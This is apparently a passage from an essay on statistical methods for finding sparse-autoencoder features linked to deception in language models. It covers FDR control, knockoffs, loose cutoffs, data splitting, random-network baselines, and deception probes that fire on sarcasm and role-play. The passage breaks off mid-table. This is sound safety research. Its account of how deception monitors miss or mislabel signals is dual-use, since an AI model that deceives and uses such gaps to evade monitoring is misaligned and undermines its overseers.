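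Next, the researcher fits one model that predicts the label from all the features and all the twins together, and measures how much the model relies on each. In Enkhbayar's version, this measure is the absolute size of the coefficient, and the statistic for feature j is

Wⱼ = |coefficient of feature j| − |coefficient of its twin|.

A large positive W means the model relied on the feature much more than on its twin. A null feature and its twin are interchangeable, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with a strongly negative W therefore estimates how many null features have an equally strong positive W by chance.

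The last step uses that estimate to set the cutoff. In the version called knockoff+, the researcher reports every feature with W at or above the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

If 50 features have W of at least t and 4 have W of −t or less, the ratio is (4 + 1)/50, which meets q = 0.10. The added 1 makes the rule slightly more cautious, and Barber and Candès found it necessary for controlling the FDR when very few features pass. It also means that at q = 0.10 the researcher reports at least ten features or none, because the ratio is always above 0.10 with fewer than ten. A model with three real deception features and no others would usually yield an empty list, however strong those three were.

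The method also tests a narrower hypothesis than a separate test on each feature would. Its null hypothesis is that a feature adds nothing to the prediction once the other features are known. If two features predict deception equally well and always activate together, each may count as null because the other makes it redundant.

Barber and Candès proved that knockoff+ holds the FDR at or below q for a linear model with Gaussian noise and more observations than features. Enkhbayar used a later version, Model-X knockoffs, which makes no assumption about how the label depends on the features but requires the researcher to know the features' joint distribution.

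### Enkhbayar's test on film reviews

Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters, and an existing SAE with 32,768 features for one of its middle layers. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, built a Gaussian twin for each, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unneeded coefficients to zero. With q = 0.1, the cutoff for W was 0.158, and 129 features passed. Meeting the target with that many features implies that at most 11 had W of −0.158 or less.

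W was positive for 332 of the 512 features. If every feature were null and the twins were good imitations, W would be positive for about 256, and 332 would be extremely unlikely. So some of these features very probably carry information about sentiment. The results don't fully support several of Enkhbayar's other conclusions.

Missing the cutoff does not show that the 383 features are noise, so it does not support the claim that about 75% of the features "represent noise or spurious correlations". Taylor and colleagues object to the same inference in brain imaging because treating a result below the threshold as a zero effect amounts to confirming the null hypothesis, which a significance test cannot do. With knockoffs, a feature can also miss the cutoff because another feature carries the same information, or because its knockoff resembles it too closely. Enkhbayar's construction makes the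 second problem more likely because it uses a single setting for how far all 512 knockoffs differ from their originals, and the most redundant combination of features limits that setting. A few near-duplicates could therefore weaken the test for every feature.

Enkhbayar also claims that the features with the most negative W are "actively misleading", and that a search by correlation would have selected them. Under the knockoff method, a null feature should have a negative W about half the time, and the cutoff relies on this. The study includes no search by correlation for comparison. It also doesn't apply BH to the same data, so it can't show how many false features knockoffs removed that this simpler correction would have let through.

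Enkhbayar is wrong to suggest that at most 10% of these 129 discoveries are false. A safety report could instead say that the procedure aims to keep the false share at or below 10% on average, or about 13 false features in a list of this length. That claim is nearly as strong, but the report would also have to say that the average depends on the assumptions behind the twins.

Those assumptions are doubtful here. Enkhbayar writes in the introduction that the method assumes nothing about normality, but acknowledges in the abstract that the twins come from a Gaussian distribution. SAE activations are zero most of the time and never negative. Feature 26371, third on Enkhbayar's list by W, is active on only 5.2% of the inputs. A Gaussian twin is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so the feature and its twin are easy to tell apart, but the coin-toss argument depends on their being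 interchangeable. This may or may not have pushed the true error rate far above 10%. Enkhbayar could have checked by shuffling the sentiment labels many times, which makes every feature null, and counting how often the method still reported any features.

Enkhbayar also supports the quality of the selected features by reporting that their average W is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest. But the features were selected for having a high W, so a gap was certain. Random numbers from a bell curve, split at the top quarter, would give a ratio of about 2. The observed 5.4 is well above that, which suggests some real signal, but it can't serve as independent confirmation.

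The other number is a classifier's accuracy of 77.4%, which Enkhbayar compares with 50% for random guessing. The classifier was scored on the same sentences it was trained on. The paper attributes the figure to the selected features alone in one place, and to all 512 features plus their 512 twins in another. If the second is right, 50% is far too low a baseline. An ordinary least-squares fit with 1,024 inputs of pure noise would correctly classify about 72% of 4,096 coin-toss labels, though Enkhbayar's penalty would lower that figure. Testing the classifier on new sentences would have shown whether it does better than random guessing.

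For safety work, the first cut from 32,768 features to 512 may be the most serious limitation. It does not use the labels, so it does not bias the test, but it keeps only the features that are most active on average. A feature that activates only when a model conceals something could be inactive on nearly all inputs, and the cut would then remove it before the test. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the cut may lose rare but important features, but the method needs more labelled examples than features. The concealment search on Llama 3.3 70B had 7,146 responses and 65,536 features, so using the method there would have meant discarding about nine-tenths of the features first.

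Finally, knockoffs are partly random, and Enkhbayar drew them only once. Ramdas (2026), in *The stable false discovery rate*, notes that a new draw can change which features a researcher selects from the same data, and that ordinary analysis choices can do the same. He ran BH 120 times at q = 0.10 on a well-known set of 7,129 gene measurements from 38 leukaemia patients, varying the treatment of weak signals, the statistical test and the share of patients included. The number of discoveries ranged from 178 to 951, and only 66 measurements were selected in all 120 runs.

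In a separate group of 34 patients, about 51% of the measurements selected most consistently across the lists held up, compared with 5.5% of the least consistent. Ramdas therefore proposes scoring each finding from 0 to 1 by how well it survives a set of analyses that researchers chose in advance, and shows how to control the expected share of the total score that goes to null findings. Without a method like this, or a single analysis fixed beforehand, a researcher could run all 120 versions, publish the one with 951 discoveries, and truthfully state that it used q = 0.10.

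## The case for loose cutoffs in exploratory searches

FDR control limits the expected share of false findings in a list, but not how many real features the researcher leaves off it. A researcher who reports nothing has a false discovery rate of zero. In the 10,000-feature example, a researcher who used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 0.20 would miss nearly all of the 100 features that track deception.

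People who defend loose cutoffs think a first search should accept more false leads in order to miss fewer features. A screen, or quick search through many features, is meant to find leads, and somebody checks each one before anyone relies on it. A false lead wastes perhaps an hour of computing and some reading, but a missed feature may never get a second look. If that feature was the only internal sign that a model was concealing something, missing it could do more harm than thousands of wasted checks.

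SAEs may also be best suited to finding leads. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, and they include auditing and safety among the uses. A researcher looking for unknown signs of deception can't start with a short list of hypotheses, so the number of tests will be large, and correcting for them will cause a large loss of statistical power.

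### When a lead is worth checking

How loose a screen should be depends on the costs of the two errors. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, argue that it makes little sense to feel strongly about false positives or misses without knowing the context. Simple arithmetic turns this into a rule. Let P be the probability that a lead is real, C the cost of a wasted check, and B the net benefit of catching a real feature, after paying for the check. The expected gain from checking the lead is

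P × B − (1 − P) × C,

which is positive when

P > C/(B + C).

Suppose that catching a real feature is worth 50 wasted checks. A feature is then worth checking if its chance of being real is above 1/51, or about 2%. In the 10,000-feature example, about 9% of the features with p below 0.05 are real, so that list is well worth checking even though about 91% of it is false. Only about 1.7% of the features with p between 0.05 and 0.20 are real, which is just under the threshold. If catching a real feature is worth 100 wasted checks, the threshold drops to about 1% and these features are worth checking too.

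| Features checked | Real | Null | Gain if B = 50C | Gain if B = 100C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 50 | 495 | 2,005C | 4,505C |
| p between 0.05 and 0.20 | 25 | 1,485 | −235C | 1,015C |

The answer changes at about B = 59C. Nobody can estimate the value of catching a deception feature that precisely, so reasonable people could apply the rule to the same search and disagree about whether to use the looser cutoff.

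The 1.7% is also an average. Under the same assumptions, a feature with p = 0.05 has about a 3.3% chance of being real, and one with p = 0.20 about 0.9%. A researcher who applied the rule to each feature separately would set the cutoff at about p = 0.09 if B = 50C and about p = 0.18 if B = 100C.

The share of real features matters even more than B and C. If only 10 of the 10,000 features were real, about 0.17% of those with p between 0.05 and 0.20 would be real, and checking them would be worthwhile only if B were about 600C. If a quarter were real, B would only have to be about twice C. Anyone who defends a loose cutoff by comparing B with C is therefore also assuming something about how common deception features are.

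The rule also applies only if the team has time for all the checks, and a cutoff of 0.20 produces 2,055 of them. A team with time for 100 should check the 100 features with the smallest p-values, and then it doesn't matter whether the cutoff was 0.05 or 0.20.

Finally, the rule justifies checking a feature but not publishing a claim about it. A reader who learns that a feature is linked to deception may build a monitor on it, and a false claim then does far more harm than one wasted check. If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the same formula sets the threshold at 50%. Features with p between 0.05 and 0.20 fall far short of that. Pawitan and Sjölander see a similar difference between scientists, who may worry more about missing a discovery, and the public, who dislike being misled by false positives.

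### Statisticians who oppose routine adjustment

Some researchers go further and reject routine correction for multiple tests altogether. They often cite the epidemiologist Rothman (1990), who argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* that reducing false positives always increases misses. He also objected to the premise of the usual corrections, the "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation to consider for any observation. Because empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws, he thought that unusual associations deserved investigation. He claimed that not adjusting would lead to fewer errors of interpretation when the data are "not random numbers but actual observations on nature".

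We can test that last claim on the 10,000-feature example by counting false reports and misses together. With 100 real features, an uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 produces 495 false reports and 50 misses, or 545 errors. The Bonferroni correction misses nearly all 100 and makes almost no false reports, so it produces about 100 errors. If 2,500 of the features were real, the uncorrected cutoff would produce 1,625 errors and Bonferroni about 2,490. So Rothman's claim holds only where real associations are common. This count treats the two errors as equally bad, which defenders of loose cutoffs would dispute.

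Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that correcting for multiple tests doesn't require anyone to believe that everything is due to chance. Two true null hypotheses are enough to roughly double the risk of a false positive. Frane also thinks that catching more real effects doesn't justify a loose cutoff, since any loosening does that. The proper way to reduce misses is to collect a larger sample. When early research can't do so, he thinks researchers should hold back their claims until a stronger study confirms the trend.

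Frane points out that researchers need not accept the null hypothesis or stop investigating after a non-significant result. They could therefore follow his advice and still check every feature with p below 0.20, as long as they don't present those features as findings in the paper.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, have a different objection. They rarely believe that an effect in social science, their field, is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's direction or size badly wrong. They would replace corrections with a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and pulls each estimate towards the overall average, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates.

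Their example is a programme for premature and low-birth-weight infants, run at eight sites. Separate tests found a significant effect at seven sites, an FDR procedure at six and the Bonferroni correction at five. The corrections require stronger evidence for significance but don't change the estimates, whereas the multilevel model adjusts each site's estimate using data from the other sites.

People sometimes cite the title of Gelman and colleagues' paper in support of uncorrected tests, but the paper gives little support to a cutoff of 0.20. Shrinking the estimates is itself cautious. Gelman and colleagues also accept that FDR control may make particular sense in genetics, where researchers expect some real effects among a vast number of zeros. A search through thousands of SAE features for deception is probably closer to a genetics study than to a comparison of eight sites running the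 same programme.

Their simple model would also work badly there because it assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve. If the average effect is close to zero, the model multiplies each estimate by v/(v + s²), where v is the variance of the true effects and s² is the sampling variance. In the example with 100 real features in 10,000, this factor is about 0.04, so the model would shrink the estimates for real and null features alike by about 96%. A researcher would need a model that allows for many zeros and a few large effects.

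### What genomics does with loose cutoffs

Geneticists have tried both loose and strict cutoffs. According to Pawitan and Sjölander, researchers from the 1980s to the early 2000s tested individual candidate genes for links to complex diseases, and few of the findings replicated. When it became possible to test millions of genetic variants at once, geneticists adopted a cutoff of 0.00000005, based on the Bonferroni correction. This cutoff misses many real variants, but geneticists still agree on it because they remember how much effort they wasted on false leads, which was evidently more than they had expected.

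Other parts of genomics use looser standards, usually as FDR targets. Labonte, Kegerreis and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of alterations in macrophage activation associated with disease activity*, compared gene activity in lupus patients and healthy people. They set q at 0.20 in advance because they worried more about excluding real genes than including false ones, which they planned to remove through other analyses. In patients with inactive disease, 1,260 genes met this target in one group of immune cells, and none did in B cells or T cells. Even a loose FDR target can therefore yield no genes, which would almost never happen with a cutoff of p below 0.20 across thousands of genes.

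Provençal, Suderman and colleagues (2014), in *Association of Childhood Chronic Physical Aggression with a DNA Methylation Signature*, also used a cutoff of 0.20, partly to generate hypotheses. They compared chemical marks on the DNA of 8 men who had been highly aggressive as children with those of 12 who had not. At q = 0.20, 448 gene promoters (the stretches of DNA where a gene's activity starts) differed between the groups, compared with 60 at 0.05. If the FDR guarantee holds, about 90 of the 448 would be false on average, so the looser cutoff probably added about 300 real differences.

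They then confirmed several sites with two other laboratory methods, but on the same 20 men. That can catch measurement errors, but it can't show whether the groups differed by chance, since the same men would differ in the same way again. Rerunning the same responses with a different interpretability tool has the same weakness.

The documentation for GSEA, a widely used program that tests whole sets of related genes, recommends a q cutoff of 0.25. It describes a result at this level as likely to be valid three times out of four, which is reasonable when researchers want candidates for later validation. This recommendation applies only when the program estimates chance results by shuffling sample labels, the stricter of its two methods. With the other method, the recommended cutoff is 0.05. Gandhi, Elkhanany and colleagues (2020), in *Contribution of Immune Cells to Glucocorticoid Receptor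 Expression in Breast Cancer*, used 0.25 and gave the same reason, and looked for gene sets that passed in two separate collections of patients.

These researchers all loosened q rather than using p below 0.20. *EWAS in a polyphenol dense, DNA methylation-targeted, controlled diet and lifestyle study* (Fitzgerald, Hodges and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to the deception search. The researchers looked for changes at about 866,000 DNA sites in 38 men, some of whom had followed a special diet and lifestyle programme for eight weeks. No site passed an FDR of 0.05. They had expected this because the study was small, so they had also fixed two uncorrected cutoffs in advance.

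| Uncorrected cutoff | Programme group | Control group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 676 | 286 | about 866 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 13 | about 87 |

Fitzgerald and colleagues call these results exploratory and hypothesis-generating only, and say that none survived correction. That is good disclosure by the usual standards. But both groups had fewer changed sites than chance should produce, so the counts are no evidence that any of the 676 is real. They don't prove that all of them are null either, because neighbouring sites are often correlated, which makes such counts vary a lot.

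The paper nevertheless discusses what the genes near these sites do and describes the changes as biologically coherent. Although the loose cutoff was fixed beforehand and the results were labelled as exploratory, readers could not see from this how weak the leads were. Printing the number expected by chance next to each count would have made that clear.

### Screening on one set of data and confirming on another

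Defenders of loose cutoffs rely on a later check of the selected features, and the simplest way to do this is to split the data. The researcher searches one part freely, picks some features, and tests only those on the other part. Because the second part played no role in choosing the features, the researcher only has to correct for the number tested there. For language models, all responses to the same prompt have to stay in the same part, or the two parts won't be independent.

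Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built a method called HypotheSAEs on this principle. It looks for features of texts that predict something about them, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks. They trained small SAEs, with about 1,000 features, on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a whole text. (The method therefore studies the texts, not the workings of the model that produced them.) The search then has three further steps:

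1. A regression predicts the target from all the features, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.
2. A language model reads texts with high and low activations of each feature and writes a description, such as "asks a question directly to the reader".
3. Another language model marks which held-out texts fit each description, and a second regression tests whether the 20 descriptions predict the target there.

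The first step uses no p-value, so researchers can make it as loose as they want. The last step uses the Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, with a cutoff of 0.0025. Correcting for all 1,000 features would have required a cutoff of 0.00005. Across three datasets (headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress), 45 of the 60 descriptions passed.

The Congress data also show that letting 100 descriptions through the screen instead of 20 raised the number of significant ones from 15 to 33. The descriptions that failed weren't necessarily chance findings, since a description can also fail because it is inaccurate or overlaps with another. This method tests the name as well as the feature, which would be useful for deception features, whose automatic names have proved unreliable.

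Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, used a longer series of checks on a model that reconstructs the paths of neutrinos from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. They note that some of the 1,024 features may look strongly associated with a concept by chance, so they divided a million simulated events into five separate sets: two for training and checking the SAE, one for finding candidate features, one for testing them and one for interventions.

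They ranked the features on the third set and retested the best on the fourth. They compared events that were similar in brightness, number of light pulses and other properties, to see whether a feature tracked the concept itself or something that often accompanies it. They then retrained the SAE from three other random starting points. Only a few features passed these checks. The best one separated bright, clean events from dim, noisy ones with a score of 0.91 on fresh data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.79 when they matched the events. A similar feature appeared in all four SAEs and passed the tests in three. Another feature, for noisy events, passed the fresh-data test in only one of the four.

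A loose screen makes confirmation harder, because more features reach the second stage and the correction there is stricter. Suppose the researcher in the 10,000-feature example screens at 0.05 or 0.20, then tests the survivors on fresh responses, using the Bonferroni correction to keep the risk of any false confirmation at or below 5%. The table shows how many of the 100 real features the researcher can expect to confirm with each cutoff.

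| Fresh responses, compared with the screen | Confirmed after a 0.05 screen | Confirmed after a 0.20 screen |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times as many | 25 | 29 |
| 9 times as many | 49 | 71 |

With an even split, the looser screen gains nothing. It helps only if the second stage is much more powerful than the first. If no such follow-up is planned, screening at 0.20 mostly yields false leads.

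When data are too scarce to split, a researcher can test everything at once under a weaker guarantee. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, tests about 10,000 SAE features this way to find differences between groups in written survey answers. His method limits the probability of k or more false positives, where the researcher chooses k. With k = 10, a team accepts up to nine false leads but keeps the chance of ten or more at 5%. He designed the method for datasets of only a few hundred texts, although the guarantee is approximate and becomes more accurate as the sample grows.

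Even the crudest way of achieving this, multiplying the Bonferroni cutoff by k, would raise the cutoff for 10,000 features from 0.000005 to 0.00005 with k = 10. Carlson uses resampling to account for correlations between features, which can loosen the cutoff further. He also extends the method to limit the probability that the share of false findings in a list exceeds a chosen level. This lets a team explore widely and still tell readers how many false leads to expect.

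### Collecting more data instead

Paul Bogdan, a neuroscientist who works on interpretability, thinks researchers in the field should rarely have to settle for a weak p-value, because more data is usually easy to collect. Someone who gets a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 should run more examples and aim for p below 0.001. With a p-value of 0.15, they would need even more data.

He supports this with results from psychology. When other researchers repeated published studies, main effects with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, while those between 0.005 and 0.05 replicated 28% of the time. Papers in which more than a third of the significant p-values were above 0.01 replicated 33% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest.

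Real effects tend to produce very small p-values. If a study has an 80% chance of reaching p below 0.05, about three-quarters of its significant results will be below 0.01 and about two-fifths below 0.001. A paper full of results near 0.04 therefore suggests low power or selective reporting. The exact replication rates from psychology may not carry over to model features, because psychologists test different kinds of hypotheses and have had stronger incentives to select their results. But the psychology effects had all passed 0.05, and there is no reason to expect features that failed it to replicate more often.

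In the 10,000-feature example, a researcher with four times as many responses and a cutoff of 0.001 would find about 74 real features and 10 false ones. A cutoff of 0.20 on the original data finds slightly more real features, but also 1,980 false ones. The extra responses have to be independent of one another, which Bogdan regards as essential.

Splitting the data is also less useful when data are easy to collect. A geneticist may save money by measuring only the promising genes in the second sample. An interpretability researcher gains very little by measuring only the promising features, because one pass through an SAE gives the activations of all its features, as Movva and colleagues point out. In the last row of the table above, the researcher used ten times the original number of responses in total and confirmed 71 real features. Testing all 10,000 features on all of those responses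 at once, with the Bonferroni correction, would find about 95. Splitting is still worthwhile when each check takes a lot of work, such as reading texts or intervening on the feature, or when the researcher wants to explore the first part of the data without a fixed plan.

Bogdan's advice works best for behaviour that researchers can produce on demand, for example by instructing a model to lie. Spontaneous deception may be rare, and an auditor investigating a real incident may have only a few dozen examples and no way to get more. A loose screen is easiest to defend in that case, because a strict one would probably find nothing. But the auditor would also have no fresh examples for confirming the results, and would have to check them another way, such as by changing the feature inside the model and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

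## The case that chance findings are not the main error

Correcting for multiple tests and repeating a search on fresh responses protect against chance findings, but not against features that really are more active in deceptive responses for reasons that have little to do with deception. Suppose a model apologises in 60% of its deceptive responses and 40% of its honest ones, and one feature is active exactly when the model apologises. With 350 responses of each kind, the difference has a p-value of about 0.00000007, which passes the Bonferroni correction for 65,536 features. With 3,500 of each, the p-value is below 10⁻⁶⁰, so more data makes the feature look more convincing. Fresh data from the same source will also confirm the difference.

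FDR control works as intended here. It tests only for an association with the label, and this feature has one, so it is a true discovery. The researcher errs by calling it a deception feature, which is a claim about meaning, or by saying that it makes the model deceive, which is a claim about cause. The concealment search on Llama 3.3 70B may include such a case. Feature 6725, for stock phrases about being an AI language model, easily passed the Bonferroni correction, but two sets of responses can differ in how often they use such phrases only because of style.

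### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named their paper after the 2009 brain scan of a dead fish. They use "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. They distinguish four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple tests.
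- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the kind the researcher is looking for fits the model badly. This would happen in a search for one deception feature if the model had no single direction for deception.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** A researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from the activations, for example, and reports that the model computes that concept.

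FDR control deals with part of the estimation error and none of the other three failures. Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deepest problem. Their smallest example is a model with two internal units that both copy the input, and an output that is on whenever either unit is on. A researcher who switches off one unit sees no change, because the other keeps the output on, and may conclude that the unit does nothing. An explanation that mentions only one unit fits perfectly, whichever unit it mentions. Testing more inputs cannot distinguish these explanations, but forcing either unit on while the input is off turns the output on, which shows that each unit can drive it. An ablation test could miss a deception feature with a backup in the same way.

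The "dead salmon" demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones, so the model has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each review, and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the review's sentiment. Several correlations had p below 0.05. The researchers deliberately applied no correction for multiple comparisons, and they expect that either Bonferroni or the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would remove these weak correlations.

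A simple probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than guessing. Random layers transform the words of a review but preserve information about them, so a review that contains "awful" still produces different activations from one that contains "wonderful". The association between activations and sentiment is therefore real, and with enough reviews it will remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. A researcher would still be wrong to conclude that the network has learned what sentiment is.

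### Random networks as a baseline

Méloux and colleagues propose to compare the trained network with randomised copies of itself. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the real network and on B random copies, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the p-value is below 0.05 if at most four match the real network. The null hypothesis is now that a random network is enough for the probe to succeed, which is closer to what people want to rule out when they claim that a model has learned something.

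This test changed the results a good deal. On 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. Another experiment used the small model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. Its control randomised everything except the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly ahead.

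The authors point out that a layer that fails this test may still contain plenty of information about the target. The test measures how much the trained layers add to what the words provide. The same issue arises with deception, because lies and honest answers usually differ in wording, and a random network also passes on much of that difference.

The method suits a single probe better than a search through thousands of features. A researcher running 10,000 tests would need about 200,000 random copies to reach the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.000005. A particular SAE feature also has no obvious counterpart in a random network. Shuffling the labels takes far less compute, but it tests only for chance. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work meant to produce hypotheses, so their criticism applies to publishing a deception feature as a finding, not to listing candidates.

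SAEs trained on random networks also do well on the scores that researchers use to judge SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and used it to judge which tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, these descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They worked no better than chance in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. A clear, accurate description such as "references to dishonesty" is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a concept of dishonesty.

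Heap and colleagues did find one difference. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while features from the later layers of trained networks were less tied to single tokens. They recommend that researchers routinely include a randomised baseline and measure how abstract the features are.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE, either fixing them at random values or holding them close to their starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when single features were used to predict a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 when features were used to edit the model's behaviour. Interventions therefore cannot settle every doubt about a set of features, since a largely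 random set can also support successful edits.

They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, although the SAEs reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. Deception is presumably rare in the ordinary text that researchers train SAEs on. If an SAE has no feature for deception, a search can at best find features for things that tend to accompany it, and those features can have very small p-values.

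### Deception probes that fire on honest text

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in two existing deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had trained one probe on instructions to complete facts truthfully or falsely, and the other on role-played situations in which a character has a reason to lie.

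The new test prompts lead the model to say false things without trying to fool anyone. In one, the model completes a sentence about the Mona Lisa sarcastically. In another, it plays an actor rehearsing a scene and recites a student's made-up excuse for late homework. Every response counts as honest, so any that a probe flags is a false positive.

| Honest text | Flagged by the instructed-facts probe | Flagged by the role-play probe |
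|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games, counterfactuals, recited lines | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| A medieval peasant's mistaken beliefs | 4% | 96% |
| A visiting alien, paraphrased lies, translated lies | below 36% | below 36% |

Unlike the false positives in earlier sections, which disappear on fresh data, these errors come from probes that have a real and repeatable link to the labels in their training data. No correction for multiple tests would have removed the errors.

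Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false statements or deception as a subject, and don't distinguish a lie from a harmless line in a play. Deception as a subject explains less than the other two, because the probes mostly didn't flag the paraphrases and translations, which also repeated lies. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these probes and conditions. The exact rates also depend on the threshold for flagging a text, and a stricter threshold would flag fewer jokes but miss more lies. In addition, the instructed-facts probe was trained on unfinished statements, but the test averaged its scores over whole responses.

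SAE features have a similar weakness. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that a feature that responds to recurring words can look like a feature for reasoning. The paper attributes this to the sparsity penalty, which favours recurring cues that a few features can represent over behaviours that can take many wordings. It recommends treating a correlation between a feature and a behaviour as a hypothesis, and paraphrasing the texts that activate the feature most strongly. In the example of the apologising model, a researcher could rewrite the lies without the apologies and see whether the feature stays active.

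### What an association implies about an intervention

Besides monitoring a deception feature, developers may want to suppress it to make the model more honest. Guo and colleagues proved in October 2026 that associations do not in general determine what such an intervention will do.

Suppose two activations, a and b, are equal on every ordinary prompt, and the model's output could be a, b, or 3b − 2a. All three formulas give the same number on every ordinary prompt, so they produce the same correlations, p-values and probe coefficients. If a researcher then raises a by 1 and leaves b alone, the output rises by 1 under the first formula, stays the same under the second, and falls by 2 under the third. The researcher cannot learn even the direction of this effect by observing ordinary prompts, however many they collect, because the intervention creates a combination of activations that no ordinary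 prompt produces.

The proof covers any intervention that, on average, moves the activations partly in a direction in which they never vary naturally. Without further assumptions about the model, the effect of such an intervention could have any size and either sign. In the paper's data, nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the observed variation, partly because each comparison used at most eleven prompts, whose activations can vary in no more than ten directions. A larger set of prompts would cover more directions, but would still not explore any part of the activations that a shared template holds constant.

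A researcher who has the model itself can do better than observe it. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt and shows how much the output would respond to a small change in each activation. Guo and colleagues define the predicted effect of an intervention, which they call its attribution, as

α = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F,

where Δ is the change that the intervention makes to the activations and ∇F is the gradient of the output. They compared this prediction with one from a linear probe, in four models and on tasks such as naming capital cities and simple arithmetic. None of the tasks involved deception. When they removed single features, and the removal had some effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. The probe did so in 17–35%.

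Random guessing would score 50%, so the probe's poor score needs explaining. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature that was active only on earlier tokens, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong. In three of the four models, around a third of the selected features had an effect that the probe put at or near zero. Much of the poor score comes from not reading the earlier tokens. Probes that read every token mostly avoided this problem, although they still overstated the effects overall.

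A feature can pass a correction for false discoveries and still have little effect on a model's output. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a statistical method that used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selected 39 features. Removing the top-ranked one barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. This example was chosen afterwards as an illustration. In a broader comparison on new prompts, features chosen by gradient had larger effects than features chosen by correlation or rank tests for every model and task. They also had larger effects than the Benjamini-Hochberg selection in three of the four models, but smaller effects on average in the fourth.

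Another study from October 2026, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, measured how often a strong association comes with a matching effect. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers of each of two small Pythia models. They used much simpler concepts than deception, pairing each feature with a next token that was unusually common when the feature was active. They took the 600 features with the strongest associations, of which 405 had enough data for the full test. Typically, the associated token was about 55 times as common when the feature was active as it was overall. The researchers then removed each feature's contribution and checked whether this worsened the model's predictions of that token more than its other predictions.

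The ablation supported 45% of these features, compared with 0.5% of control features for a different concept that were active about as often and as strongly. Selecting features by strong association therefore raised the success rate about ninetyfold, which makes it a very good way to find candidates. More than half of the candidates still failed, even though associations this strong are very unlikely to be due to chance.

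The 45% is a rough figure. The ablation test could miss real effects, so the researchers tried it on directions they had built to influence the concept's token. It detected 90% of them in the smaller model, but in the larger one this check often failed because removing the directions had the opposite of the intended effect. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% had the expected effect, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. If the features that were too rare to test were counted as failures, the 45% would fall to 31%. The researchers also revised their method after a first run, which gave 46% for the selected features and 7% for the controls.

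*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) uses a different standard and reports a lower failure rate. Among SAE features whose direction closely matched a known concept, 9% were inert in a well-trained SAE, meaning they never activated when the concept was present. The figure was 77% in a degraded SAE and 14% in a small test on GPT-2. The gap between association and cause evidently varies a lot with the quality of the SAE and the definition of success.

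Some uses don't require a cause. A monitor only has to recognise deception in new situations, and Gupta and colleagues note that a feature may be useful for detection even if steering with it fails. They ask researchers to state whether they are claiming that a behaviour occurs, that it has consequences or that something in particular causes it, and to match the evidence to the claim. Applied to a single feature, that advice leads to different tests:

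| Claim | Test that could refute it |
|---|---|
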